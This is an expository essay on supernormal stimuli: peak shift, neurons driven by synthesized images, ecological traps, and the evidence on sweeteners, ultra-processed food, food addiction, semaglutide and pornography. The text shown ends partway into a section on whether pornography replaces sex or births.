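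Artificial neural networks, programs made of simple units whose connections change with training, show these biases too. Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998), in *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, trained networks on tasks that experimenters had set for animals and obtained peak shift and the effects of intensity. *Neural network for female mate preference, trained by a genetic algorithm* (Kamo, 1998) describes an earlier network by Enquist and Arak that learned to tell males of the right species from others. It then responded more to an exaggerated male than to any it had trained on, although nobody had built in a preference for exaggeration. But such networks have very few units and may recognise patterns quite differently from a bird, so they show that a simple detector can acquire the bias, but not how often animals acquire it this way.

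### Selection on one side only

A newly hatched chick has had no chance to learn which stimuli go unrewarded. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, applied the logic of peak shift to the animal's ancestors instead. Ancestral birds that brooded undersized objects wasted effort on pebbles and on eggs that would never hatch, so selection weakened the response to small sizes. Eggs of twice the normal size never occurred, so birds that would have preferred them left just as many young as birds that would not, and selection could not weaken the response to sizes above the natural range.

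This explains why a preference for giant eggs could persist, but not why it arose, since a bird indifferent to giant eggs would have done equally well. We also have to assume that the response keeps rising past normal egg size. That is plausible, because a detector whose response rises up to normal size and then falls is more complicated than one whose response only rises, and the experiments on intensity show responses that keep rising in this way.

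Without a slope of this kind, unselected responses would drift. *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution* (Enquist, Arak and colleagues, 2002) reports a simulation of what happens then. In its game, a "reactor" chooses how much effort x to make when an "actor" is present, as a female bird might decide how much to invest in breeding when a male is in the territory. The reactor's payoff is x − x², which is highest when x = 0.5. The actor's payoff is x, so it always gains when the reactor makes more effort. Mutations could change an actor's appearance or how a reactor responded to each appearance.

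When only one appearance was possible, the reactors kept to the best level of effort. With two or more, the actors obtained more than that, and the excess grew with the number of appearances. At any moment most appearances were not in use, so a reactor's response to them had no effect on its reproduction and changed at random. Some of these responses became far too strong. A mutant actor with the matching appearance then did very well, and its descendants spread. Selection gradually weakened the reactors' response to that appearance, but by then their responses to others had drifted upwards.

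Drift would produce odd preferences in no particular direction, whereas Staddon's argument implies a preference for exaggeration. The preferences for large eggs and large males fit Staddon's argument better, though a few well-known examples cannot show which process is more common. Preferences produced by either process can also change. Endler and Basolo (1998) point out in *Sensory ecology, receiver biases and sexual selection* that populations differ in their sensory properties and that nervous systems keep evolving.

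How long a harmful response lasts depends on whether the signals keep changing. When Enquist and colleagues replaced the separate responses with small neural networks, the reactors still put in too much effort, though less than before. The reactors reached the best level of effort when the researchers then stopped the actors from evolving, but if they stopped the reactors instead, the actors got better at exploiting them.

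In 1996, William Rice let male fruit flies evolve for 30 to 40 generations while preventing the females from evolving in response. The males became better at mating with females that had already mated, and they fathered more offspring. Females kept with these males died at a higher rate than females kept with control males. The experiment measured harm to animals whose responses could not keep up, but it did not demonstrate supernormality because it did not isolate a single sign stimulus.

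### Images made to excite a neuron

Researchers can usually test only a few dummies on a real animal. In 2019, two groups of neuroscientists avoided this limit by using a computer to search for images that would excite particular neurons in macaque monkeys.

Carlos Ponce, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues recorded from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain that helps monkeys recognise objects. They showed a monkey images that a program had produced from lists of numbers, starting with random textures, and counted how often a neuron fired in response to each one. The program kept the lists behind the most effective images, then combined and slightly altered them to make a new set. After many rounds, the images excited neurons more than large collections of natural pictures did. Some had recognisable features, such as parts of a face, in arrangements that no monkey would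 see in nature.

In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) instead fitted an artificial neural network to the responses of sites in V4, an earlier visual area. They had a program adjust the pixels of an image until the network predicted the strongest possible firing, then showed the image to the monkey. At a typical site, the best of these images raised firing about 40 per cent above the highest level the researchers had seen with naturalistic images.

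Both experiments are unusually direct evidence that a detector's strongest response can lie outside the range of natural stimuli. However, the researchers tested only some natural images, and an untested one may produce a stronger response. More importantly, the pictures made neurons fire but did not make the monkeys court, eat or fight. Many other neurons contribute to any action, and they may have responded weakly to an image that strongly activated one of them.

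### When no supernormal response should appear

A detector that has had penalties on both sides should keep its peak where it is. In the peak shift example, adding an equally strong penalty at +1 makes the curve symmetrical and returns the peak to exactly 0. Some birds that raise cuckoo chicks have faced something like this in nature. Cuckoos often lay eggs larger than their hosts' own, so an oystercatcher's preference for giant eggs would be disastrous for these hosts. Karen Marchetti reported in 2000 that Hume's leaf warblers, small Asian songbirds, reject model eggs larger than their own.

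The response to a cue can also level off once the cue reaches its natural strength. If size in the weighted sum counts for no more than 1, a speckled giant scores 1.0, the same as a real egg, and a plain giant scores only 0.6. This removes the advantage of exaggerated dummies without making the bird avoid them. If size levels off later, at 1.5 for instance, a speckled giant still wins with a score of 1.3.

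Separate checks also protect an animal, because an object must pass every one. The digger wasp *Philanthus triangulum* hunts honeybees to feed its larvae. According to Tinbergen, a wasp first looks for a moving object of about the right size, and flies, bumblebees and even a stone on a moving thread will do. It then hovers about 10 centimetres downwind for a few seconds and leaps only if the object smells of honeybee. After seizing the object, it makes a further check, probably by touch, before stinging. Wasps seized sticks that smelled of bees but did not sting them. A visual dummy without that smell fails at the second stage, however exaggerated it looks.

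In the weighted sum, extra size made up for missing speckles. If the bird multiplied the two values instead, an egg with no speckles would score zero at any size. But a giant speckled egg could still win, so a detector also needs an upper limit on each cue to resist exaggeration completely.

In simulations by Enquist and colleagues, reactors with more receptors were on average easier to manipulate, because they could perceive more kinds of stimulus, including more to which they had no evolved response. A thousand receptors, each either on or off, can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different states, and natural selection can test an animal's response to only a tiny fraction of these.

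### Ecological and evolutionary traps

Some misfires do reduce fitness. In *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) call it an "evolutionary trap" when a sudden environmental change makes a once reliable cue lead animals into choices that lower their survival or reproduction. An ecological trap is the special case in which the animal chooses a poor place to live or breed even though a better one is available.

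In the best-known example, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males of the jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* trying to mate with brown beer bottles at a roadside in Western Australia in 1981. Females of the species are large, brown and covered with small dimples, and the bottles were brown and shiny with rows of small bumps near the base. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and two of them attracted males within half an hour. They saw six males mount bottles in all, and none left until someone removed him. One male stayed on his bottle while ants bit him. A discarded wine bottle, which was a different shade of brown and had no bumps, attracted no beetles.

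Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the bottles were supernormal, and the males' persistence makes this plausible. But they did not offer the males a choice between a bottle and a female, and a male might stay on a bottle because he can never finish mating. They also did not measure how many matings the beetles lost. The males on the bottles were clearly wasting time, and at least one was in danger. This is convincing evidence of a misfire and probably a trap, but the effect on the population is unknown.

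Insects that breed in water provide stronger evidence. Light reflected from water is partly polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly in one direction, and many mayflies and other insects use this polarisation to find water. Dry asphalt, dark glass and solar panels polarise light in the same way. Gábor Horváth and colleagues (2010) found in *Reducing the maladaptive attractiveness of solar panels to polarotactic insects* that light from solar panels was almost completely polarised at certain angles, whereas light from water is typically 30 to 70 per cent polarised. In field tests, mayflies and several kinds of fly performed their egg-laying behaviour more often above the panels than above less polarising surfaces, including water.

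This case has nearly all the evidence that the beetle case lacks. The researchers measured the cue and found it stronger than the natural one, the insects had a choice, and eggs laid on a dry panel die, so the cue is both exaggerated and empty. Dividing the panels with white lines, which do not polarise light, made them 10 to 26 times less attractive, so the insects were responding to something that the lines disrupted and not just to a large dark object. A preference test cannot establish how much the panels reduce whole populations, which depends on how many insects reach them and how much water is nearby.

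Other animals can produce the misleading stimulus. In most dance flies of the genus *Rhamphomyia*, a male brings a female a prey insect in exchange for mating. Enquist and colleagues describe two species in which males prefer females with large abdomens. In one, a large abdomen reliably indicates that a female's eggs are nearly ready. In the other, the long-tailed dance fly, females can inflate their abdomens whether or not their eggs have developed. A male that chooses an inflated female gives up his prey and probably fathers few of her young, since she is likely to mate again before she lays.

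Changes in farming can also create a trap. Singer and Parmesan (2018), in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource*, followed checkerspot butterflies in a Nevada meadow where cattle ranching had made an introduced plantain a better food for caterpillars than the native plant. The butterflies evolved a preference for the plantain. When the ranching ended, tall grass grew around the plantains and made them too cool for the caterpillars, and the population died out. The plantain was still the same plant, but the consequences of preferring it had changed. This is one of the few cases in which researchers have watched a preference evolve and then destroy the population.

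Nobody knows how common ecological traps are. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence*, counted a study as evidence of a trap only if it showed that animals liked the poorer habitat at least as much as the better one, and that they survived or reproduced less well in the poorer one. Very few studies showed both. Hale and Swearer (2016), in *Ecological traps*, found a larger literature, but most studies compared a few neighbouring sites and focused on the animals' behaviour, and few examined whether populations declined. Researchers also tend to look for traps where they already suspect one, so the share of published studies that find a trap would overstate how common traps are.

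## Sugar, sweeteners and processed food

In *Supernormal Stimuli*, the Harvard psychologist Deirdre Barrett applies Tinbergen's idea to people, who, unlike gulls, create such stimuli themselves. Her examples include sugary drinks and French fries, and she lists obesity among the problems these stimuli drive. She argues that human instincts arose to draw attention to things that were necessary but rare, and that the same instincts lead people into harm when those things are abundant. Her remedy is self-control, which a large brain makes possible.

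Barrett's account of the animal experiments goes further than the evidence. She writes that male sticklebacks ignored a real male to fight a dummy with a redder belly, but Tinbergen's 1948 paper reports no dummy that provoked a stronger response than a live rival. She also does not compare processed food with the foods for which human appetites evolved, as her claim about food requires. The result may depend on whether the comparison measures how much people like a food, whether they choose it or how much of it they eat.

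### The sweet receptor

Cells in the taste buds detect sweetness with a receptor made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. According to *Natural Sweetness and Bioactivity*, sugars, artificial sweeteners and a few sweet-tasting proteins can bind to different parts of this receptor. The receptor responds to a molecule's shape, not its energy content. Sucralose, a common sweetener, fits the receptor far better than sugar but supplies almost no energy.

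Babies like sweetness from birth. In the 1970s, the physiologist Jacob Steiner put drops of flavoured liquid on the tongues of newborns who had not yet had their first feed. Sugar made them relax their faces and suck, while bitter drops made them grimace. They had tasted fluid in the womb, but had not yet had a chance to link sweetness with being fed. Babies born without most of the upper brain reacted in much the same way, so the response does not depend on the parts of the brain that do most learning.

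If the liking for sweetness evolved because it led animals to energy from plants, animals that eat only meat should have little use for it. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, found that domestic cats cannot make a working sweet receptor. The cat's gene for T1R2 lacks 247 letters of DNA, which garbles the instructions after the gap and ends them too early. The researchers found no trace of the protein in cats' taste buds, although the gene for T1R3 was intact. Six more domestic cats, a tiger and a cheetah had the same deletion. Dogs, which enjoy sweet food, have an apparently normal gene. *Cats and Carbohydrates* reports that cats do not distinguish sugar water from plain water in choice tests. Lions show no preference for any sugar or sweetener they have been offered.

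Li and colleagues think the loss of the gene was probably an important event in the evolution of the cat's carnivorous behaviour. But the ancestors of cats may already have been living on meat, in which case losing the gene would have done them no harm. Evidence from other species strengthens the link with diet but doesn't show which came first. According to *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)*, several other meat-eating carnivores lost the same gene independently. Birds apparently lost it long ago too, but hummingbirds, which live on nectar, now detect sugar with a receptor that responds to amino acids in other animals.

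### A second check in the gut

Sucralose can taste like sugar, but the body also responds to sugar after it is swallowed. In 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues gave sugar water to mice that could not taste sweetness because they lacked a necessary protein. After several sessions, the mice preferred the spout where they had received sugar, but they developed no such preference for a spout that had given them sucralose.

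Charles Zuker's laboratory at Columbia University later gave normal mice a choice between glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K for 48 hours. *Learning of food preferences* describes how the mice drank similar amounts of both at first but strongly preferred the glucose by the end. Glucose in the gut activated a group of brainstem neurons through the vagus nerve, which connects the gut with the brain. The sweetener did not activate these neurons. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reports that when the researchers silenced either the neurons or the vagal fibres that carry the signal, mice no longer learned to prefer sugar but remained just as attracted to sweetness. Mice therefore have an inborn liking for sweet taste and a separate mechanism that learns which tastes come with sugar.

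The gut's detector for sugar is SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose into the cells of the gut wall. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that in mice bred without SGLT1, the vagus nerve no longer responded to sugar in the gut, though it still responded to fat. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* identifies glutamate as the chemical messenger that certain gut cells use to pass on the signal. *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication* (Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues, 2025) traces the signal as far as the frontal cortex.

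SGLT1 does not respond to the sweeteners that activate sweet taste receptors, but it too responds to a proxy for energy. It carries some glucose-like molecules that the body cannot burn, and these also activate the vagus nerve. Mice learn to prefer one of them to acesulfame K, just as they learn to prefer glucose. Fructose provides about as much energy as glucose, but SGLT1 does not carry it and the vagal fibres do not respond to it.

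Researchers do not yet fully understand this pathway. *Learning of food preferences* cites several studies in which animals whose vagus nerve had been cut below the diaphragm still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose. Most of the evidence comes from rodents, and *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* warns that this evidence does not establish how children choose their food.

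### Sweeteners, honey and plenty

Artificial sweeteners taste sweet but provide little or no energy. Mice learn to prefer sugar to them within two days, yet many people keep drinking diet drinks for years. These people may like the caffeine, or they may have the drinks with meals so often that energy usually does follow the sweet taste.

Sweetness without calories can also be better for health than sugar when food is plentiful, though it would be harmful in a famine. In a 2012 study by Janne de Ruyter and colleagues, 641 Dutch children, mostly of normal weight, drank one small can a day of either a sugary or a sugar-free drink for 18 months, without knowing which they had. Those on the sugar-free drink gained about a kilogram less.

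Extreme sweetness was probably rare in the ancestral environment but not absent, since honey is about four-fifths sugar and foragers such as the Hadza of Tanzania prize it. This makes concentrated sugar a less clear example of an exaggerated cue. Many people also find sugar water more pleasant as it gets sweeter only up to a point, after which they like it less, whereas oystercatchers apparently prefer ever larger eggs.

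Mixtures of fat and carbohydrate are a better candidate for a supernormal stimulus. Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, cite experiments in which people found foods with a fairly even mix of the two, such as croissants, more rewarding than foods with the same energy but mainly from one or the other, such as cheese or pretzels. Few wild foods other than milk contain both, but cooks combined them long before the food industry existed. Brunstrom and colleagues find such meals in English sources from as early as the fourteenth century.

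Constant plenty changes the payoff of eating, even when the food is ordinary. People in a village with unlimited honey might overeat too. To find out whether modern food has an effect beyond that of abundance, researchers have to give people more than enough of two different diets and measure how much they eat.

### The feeding trials

Most of these trials use Nova, a scheme that sorts foods by how manufacturers process them. Its "ultra-processed" group consists of sweets, many breakfast cereals, mass-produced bread and other industrial products made largely from extracted ingredients and additives.

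*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomised trial to compare an ultra-processed diet with an unprocessed one. Ten men and ten women lived on a hospital ward at the US National Institutes of Health for four weeks and spent two weeks on each diet, in random order. The researchers served about twice as much energy as each person needed and told everyone to eat as much or as little as they liked. They designed the two diets' meals to match in energy, sugar, salt, fibre and the balance of fat, protein and carbohydrate.

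Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, ran a longer trial called UPDATE. They randomised 55 staff of a London hospital trust, all overweight or obese and nine in ten of them women, and delivered all their food to their homes. The ultra-processed and minimally processed diets both followed the British government's advice on healthy eating. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, compared two ultra-processed diets, one with food textures that people eat quickly and the other with textures that slow them down.

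| Trial | People | Time on each diet | Difference in energy intake | Change in weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall and colleagues | 20 | 2 weeks | 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet | Up 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet, down 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one |
| Dicken and colleagues | 55 | 8 weeks | 327 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet, by participants' own reports | Down 1.05% on the ultra-processed diet, down 2.06% on the minimally processed one |
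| Forde and colleagues | 41 | 2 weeks | 369 kcal a day more on the fast diet | No difference between diets |

Participants in Hall's trial ate about a fifth more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, but the gap was shrinking. Intake fell by about 25 kcal each day on the ultra-processed diet and by about 8 on the unprocessed diet. At that rate, the two would have met about five weeks after the start of a diet, but nobody knows whether the trend would have continued. In the second week, the gap was still 459 kcal a day.

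The effect may also depend on the menu. Each participant spent one day a week in a chamber that measured their energy use, and ate meals there that were not served on other days. On those days, participants ate almost the same amount on both diets (2,651 and 2,627 kcal). Some of the weight change was probably water, because participants consumed more salt on the ultra-processed diet. Their body fat rose by 0.4 kg on that diet and fell by 0.3 kg on the other.

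In UPDATE, people lost weight even on the ultra-processed diet. Before the trial they had got about two-thirds of their energy from ultra-processed food, so this diet mainly gave them healthier versions of what they already ate. Processing alone therefore does not make people gain weight. People still lost more weight on the minimally processed diet, and the difference was larger, at 1.86 percentage points, when Dicken and colleagues compared only the first diet each person tried. The food diaries probably overstate the gap in intake, because changes in body composition implied a difference of about 170 kcal a day, roughly half of what the diaries showed.

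Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, argue that the trials do not yet show that highly processed food causes obesity. They think the effect Hall found is probably transient, and point out that none of the trials in ordinary homes found weight gain on the more processed diet. Long trials are also hard to run. In one published by Jardim and colleagues in 2026, 73 of 167 overweight or obese children dropped out.

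Rutigliani and colleagues add that obesity in the United States rose from about 12 per cent to almost 35 per cent between 1980 and 2016, while the highly processed share of the diet hardly changed. That rise is hard to explain by processing alone, though a constant share of a larger diet still means more processed food. They draw a stronger objection from a study that sorted the diets of more than 7,000 people in Spain by four definitions of processed food. Only the Nova definition linked processing with a higher body mass index.

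The trials support the fairly narrow conclusion that, when food is free and plentiful, some processed diets lead people to eat several hundred kilocalories a day more than some less processed ones, for at least two weeks.

### Why people eat more of it

Barrett's thesis suggests that processed food tastes too good to stop eating. Forde, Mars and de Graaf (2020), in *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?*, point out that Hall's trial did not confirm this. Participants' pleasantness ratings for the meals differed by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be chance, though with 20 people the result is compatible with anything from no difference to about 11 points. In UPDATE, people rated the flavours of the minimally processed diet lower, and ten people withdrew while on it, compared with none on the ultra-processed diet. But Forde and colleagues matched their two diets for liking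 and still found a 369 kcal gap in intake, so food does not have to taste better for people to eat more of it.

Protein dilution is a second explanation. According to the protein leverage hypothesis, people eat until they have had a certain amount of protein. If P is that amount in kilocalories and p is the share of energy that comes from protein, total intake is

E = P / p.

Protein supplied 15.6 per cent of the energy on Hall's unprocessed menu and 14 per cent on the ultra-processed one. To get the same amount of protein, a person would have to consume about 11 per cent more energy on the ultra-processed diet, or about 280 kcal a day from a base of roughly 2,500 kcal. Hall and colleagues conclude that protein leverage could explain at most about half of the gap. The participants did eat almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets. But it is unclear why anyone short of protein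 would not simply eat more of the high-protein foods on the tray.

Not counting drinks, the ultra-processed food also had about 85 per cent more energy per gram. The two diets matched in energy per gram only when drinks were included, because the researchers had dissolved fibre supplements in the drinks served with the ultra-processed meals. People who eat roughly the same weight of food whatever it contains would take in far more energy from the ultra-processed food.

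Eating speed has the most direct experimental support, because Forde and colleagues changed the food's texture while keeping energy density the same. Participants ate less of the food that was slower to eat, and the effect did not fade over the two weeks. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* describes an earlier 11-day trial in which people did not eat more later to make up for eating less. The slow menu in Forde's trial also had more protein and less fat than the other menu, but Forde and colleagues report that these differences did not account for the result.

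Brunstrom and colleagues reanalysed the 1,680 meals in Hall's trial and found that people ate 57 per cent more food by weight on the unprocessed diet. All 20 participants showed this pattern. They took large helpings of fruit and vegetables, and left pasta, steak and cream on their plates. Neither energy density nor eating speed predicts this result. If people ate a constant weight of food, the unprocessed meals should have weighed the same as the processed ones, and if slow chewing made people stop sooner, they should have weighed less.

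Their own explanation has two parts. The first concerns the mix of fat and carbohydrate, which they measure with a blend index,

b = 1 − |2x − 1|,

where x is carbohydrate's share of the energy from carbohydrate and fat together. A meal with equal energy from each scores 1, a meal with three times as much from carbohydrate scores 0.5, and a meal with only one of them scores 0. People ate more energy at meals with a higher index, and ultra-processed lunches averaged 0.82 against 0.74 for unprocessed ones. The second part is that people may seek out vitamins and minerals. On the unprocessed diet they could get enough of these only from bulky foods such as spinach and carrots, which left less room for energy. Manufacturers add vitamins to cereals and pancakes, so on the ultra-processed diet the vitamins came with plenty of energy.

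A statistical model built on the blend index and on fruit and vegetables accounted for 88 per cent of the difference in energy from solid food. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Brunstrom and colleagues fitted the model to the same meals that it explains. They also scored fruit and vegetables by the fraction of a meal's energy that came from low-energy foods. Adding a slice of cheese raises a meal's energy and lowers that fraction, so some of the correlation results from how the score is calculated. Although the finding about the weight of the meals is solid, the appetite for vitamins is still a hypothesis, and the participants may have chosen foods such as blueberries because they liked them.

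Eating speed and energy density could still explain much of what happens within a processed diet. People stop eating partly because the stomach has stretched and food has spent time in the mouth, which are both proxies for having eaten enough. Soft, dense food delivers a lot of energy before either signal becomes strong. This is close to the reverse of a giant egg, because the abnormal signal is the one that ends the response, and it is too weak rather than too strong.

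On this evidence, a processed diet can act as a supernormal stimulus by increasing how much people eat, even if they don't clearly like the food more. Barrett is partly right about food but emphasizes temptation, when delayed fullness may matter as much.

### Is food addictive?

Some researchers go further than Barrett and argue that processed food is addictive. The Yale Food Addiction Scale, which Ashley Gearhardt and colleagues introduced in 2009, adapts the diagnostic criteria for drug dependence to eating, with questions about cravings and failed attempts to cut down. In 2022 Gearhardt and Alexandra DiFeliceantonio argued that highly processed foods meet the criteria American health authorities had used to judge tobacco addictive, including compulsive use and strong reinforcement of behaviour.

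Sceptics reply that nobody has identified the addictive substance, and that a questionnaire based on the criteria for addiction cannot show that binge eating is an addiction. They also question the animal evidence. Rats that go without food for much of each day and then get sugar binge on it and show signs resembling withdrawal, but rats with sugar always available generally do not. The pattern of hunger and access may therefore matter more than the sugar.

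Brain imaging has not settled the dispute. Addictive drugs typically raise dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and learning, in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. In *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (2024; final journal version 2025), Darcey, Guo and colleagues tested whether a milkshake high in fat and sugar would do the same. They scanned 50 adults using a radioactive tracer that dopamine displaces, a standard method in drug research. They detected no significant dopamine release on average, and individual responses varied widely and were not significantly related to body fat.

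An earlier pilot study, *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum* (Carnell, Steele and colleagues, 2023), did report dopamine release, both in people of healthy weight and in patients with severe obesity. The larger study is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the average response was too small for this method to detect. That result counts against the claim that a milkshake affects the brain as cocaine does. Some people may still eat compulsively, and clinicians diagnose addiction from behaviour, not scans.

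### Does obesity reduce fitness?

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, heart disease and several cancers, but these mostly kill too late in life to reduce reproductive fitness much. Obesity also makes it harder for some women to conceive and tends to lower men's sperm counts, which can affect fitness more directly. But many couples now have fewer children than they could, so a modest fall in fertility may not change how many they have.

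The evidence on whether heavier people have more children is mixed. In 2010 Sean Byars, Stephen Stearns and colleagues analysed records from a decades-long health study of women in Framingham, Massachusetts. Heavier women had slightly more children, and the researchers predicted that if the pattern continued, the women's descendants would become slightly stouter. But pregnancy often leaves women heavier, so having more children may explain some of the extra weight. In 2008 Markus Jokela and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using young Americans' weights from before most of them had children. Those who were obese in early adulthood were less likely to become parents, partly because they were less likely to marry.

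Jokela's study is the better test, and it suggests that obesity can reduce fitness in at least one modern society. This may be due as much to how other people treat obese men and women as to the physical effects of obesity. Neither study measured how strongly people liked sugar or fat, so neither tests whether the drive to eat them now reduces fitness. There is good evidence that overeating in rich countries is a mismatch that harms health, but it has not yet been proven to reduce fitness.

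### Drugs that imitate fullness

After a meal, cells in the gut release the hormone glucagon-like peptide 1 (GLP-1), which slows the emptying of the stomach and reduces appetite by acting on the brain. The body breaks it down within minutes. Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, activates the same receptors but lasts long enough to be injected once a week. In a 2017 study by John Blundell and colleagues, 30 people with obesity took semaglutide for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12, some starting with the drug and others with the placebo. When they could eat as much as they wanted, they ate about a quarter less on the drug than on the placebo. They also had fewer cravings on the drug.

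In a longer trial published in 2021, John Wilding and colleagues randomly assigned 1,961 overweight or obese adults to semaglutide or a placebo, and gave both groups regular counselling on diet and exercise. After 68 weeks, the semaglutide group had lost an average of 14.9 per cent of their weight, and the placebo group 2.4 per cent. The placebo group's small loss is discouraging for Barrett's remedy, at least in the form of regular counselling.

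Semaglutide is a case of direct relief, because it produces some of the effects of a meal without the meal. That would be dangerous for a starving person, just as feeling no pain is dangerous for an injured one. In someone who already eats too much, it weakens a drive that no longer matches the body's needs. The drug does not change the food on sale, which remains as tempting, soft and plentiful as before. Wilding and colleagues followed some trial participants for a year after treatment ended and found that they had regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

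## Pornography and contraception

Pornography and contraception both allow sexual pleasure without the reproduction it used to lead to. Someone watching pornography responds to signs of a partner who is not there, while a couple using contraception respond to each other and remove only the chance of a child. Pornography may also exaggerate the signs people respond to, which contraception does not change, because pictures can be edited, multiplied and swapped every few seconds.

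### Pictures instead of partners

Sexual images can reward even animals that have no culture of looking at them. In 2005 Robert Deaner, Amit Khera and Michael Platt let thirsty male rhesus macaques choose between juice alone and juice with a brief picture of another monkey. The males gave up some juice to see a female's hindquarters, and since no mating followed, they did so for the image alone. They needed extra juice to look at the face of a low-ranking male.

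Masturbation is also far older than the camera. In 2023, Matilda Brindle and colleagues compared records from many primate species and concluded that the common ancestor of monkeys and apes probably masturbated. They think it may help males by getting rid of older sperm or flushing out infections, so ejaculating without mating does not necessarily lower a male's fitness. Pornography lowers a person's fitness only if it replaces sex that would have produced a child, or the effort of finding someone to have a child with.

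### Exaggerated bodies and constant novelty

Barrett counts pornography among her supernormal stimuli. The label is right only if pornography draws a stronger response than a real, willing partner. Hardly anyone has tested this, for practical reasons, and most experiments compare one picture with another.

In 2017 Slobodan Marković and Tara Bulut showed 456 people sets of computer-drawn female figures and asked which looked most attractive and which looked average. The figures that both men and women found most attractive had narrower waists and larger breasts and buttocks than those they judged average. This resembles peak shift, but such preferences can have limits. When Piotr Sorokowski and Bogusław Pawłowski altered the length of people's legs in pictures, viewers preferred legs about 5 per cent longer than average and liked very long legs less. Many real people have legs that long, or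 a narrower waist than average, so a preference for these traits is within the natural range. A supernormal response would have to go beyond that range.

Novelty is a better candidate. A male rat that has stopped mating with one female will often start again when a new one arrives, which biologists call the Coolidge effect. In 2000, Eric Koukounas and Ray Over found a similar pattern in men, whose arousal fell as they repeatedly watched the same erotic clip and rose again when they saw a new one. In a small experiment in 2015, Paul Joseph and colleagues showed men the same actress in six sessions and a different one in the seventh. When they watched the new actress, the men ejaculated sooner and produced more semen, with more moving sperm.

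Each new face or body may be ordinary, but nobody in the ancestral environment could have seen so many in an hour. Growing used to one partner helps to end an episode of arousal, and a stream of new images can keep delaying that, much as people can overeat soft, energy-dense food before they feel full. This is an inference from short laboratory sessions, and researchers have not shown that men stay aroused longer with a screen than with a partner.

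However, one of the few comparisons with partnered sex suggests that masturbation is less satisfying than intercourse. In 2006, Stuart Brody and Tillmann Krüger combined laboratory data from men and women who had reached orgasm through one or the other. Prolactin, a hormone that rises after orgasm, had a 400 per cent greater rise after intercourse. Brody and Krüger treat prolactin as a measure of how sated a person is, but later experiments on mice cast doubt on whether it ends arousal, so it may not measure satiety.

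### Brain scans and compulsive use

Popular accounts of pornography often cite brain imaging. Simone Kühn and Jürgen Gallinat scanned 64 healthy men in 2014. Those who watched more pornography had less grey matter in one part of the striatum, and another part responded less to sexual pictures. Because each man had only one scan, the study cannot show whether pornography had changed the men's brains or whether men with such brains watch more of it.

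In the same year, Valerie Voon and colleagues compared 19 men who had compulsive sexual behaviour with 19 who did not. Explicit videos produced more activity in the compulsive men's ventral striatum and two related regions. These men also reported more desire but did not like the videos more than the others did.

In 2017, Mateusz Gola and colleagues measured responses to erotic pictures separately from responses to the expectation of them, in 28 men seeking treatment for their pornography use and 24 who were not. Before each erotic picture, the men saw a symbol that meant one might follow. The patients' ventral striatum responded more strongly to the symbol than the other men's did, but no more strongly to the pictures. Since the symbol was arbitrary, the men must have learned its meaning. A stronger innate response to an exaggerated sign should have appeared when they saw the pictures.

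In 2015, Nicole Prause and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brains of 122 people. Those who had trouble controlling their viewing of pornography responded less to sexual images than the others did, which Prause took as evidence against addiction. Critics replied that heavy users may have become used to such images. None of these four experiments can show that pornography is supernormal, because none measured the response to a real partner.

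Psychiatrists also disagree about how to classify compulsive pornography use. The American Psychiatric Association rejected a proposed diagnosis of hypersexual disorder in 2012. The World Health Organization's current classification, in force since 2022, includes compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, but as an impulse control disorder rather than an addiction. Distress that comes entirely from moral disapproval is not enough for that diagnosis.

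In a representative American survey that Joshua Grubbs and colleagues published in 2019, 11 per cent of men and 3 per cent of women agreed at least partly that they were addicted to pornography. People who thought pornography was wrong were more likely to call themselves addicted than people who watched as much but had no moral objection. In 2024, Beáta Bőthe and colleagues used a questionnaire about symptoms and found that about 3 per cent of 82,243 people in 42 countries were at risk of problematic use. The respondents had volunteered for a survey about sex, so the true share could be higher or lower.

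In one of the few randomised trials, David Fernandez and colleagues asked about half of 176 students who regularly watched pornography to give it up for a week. On average, these students had no more withdrawal symptoms than those who carried on, although craving may have increased among the heaviest users who also reported problems. A week is short, but withdrawal symptoms usually appear within days of stopping a drug that causes physical dependence.

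### Does pornography replace sex or births?

Young Americans are having less sex than they used to. Peter Ueda and colleagues reported in 2020 that the share of men aged 18 to 24 who had not had sex in the past year rose from 19 per cent in 2000–2002 to 31 per cent in 2016–2018. Online pornography spread over the same period, but so did smartphones and video games, and more young adults were living with their parents.

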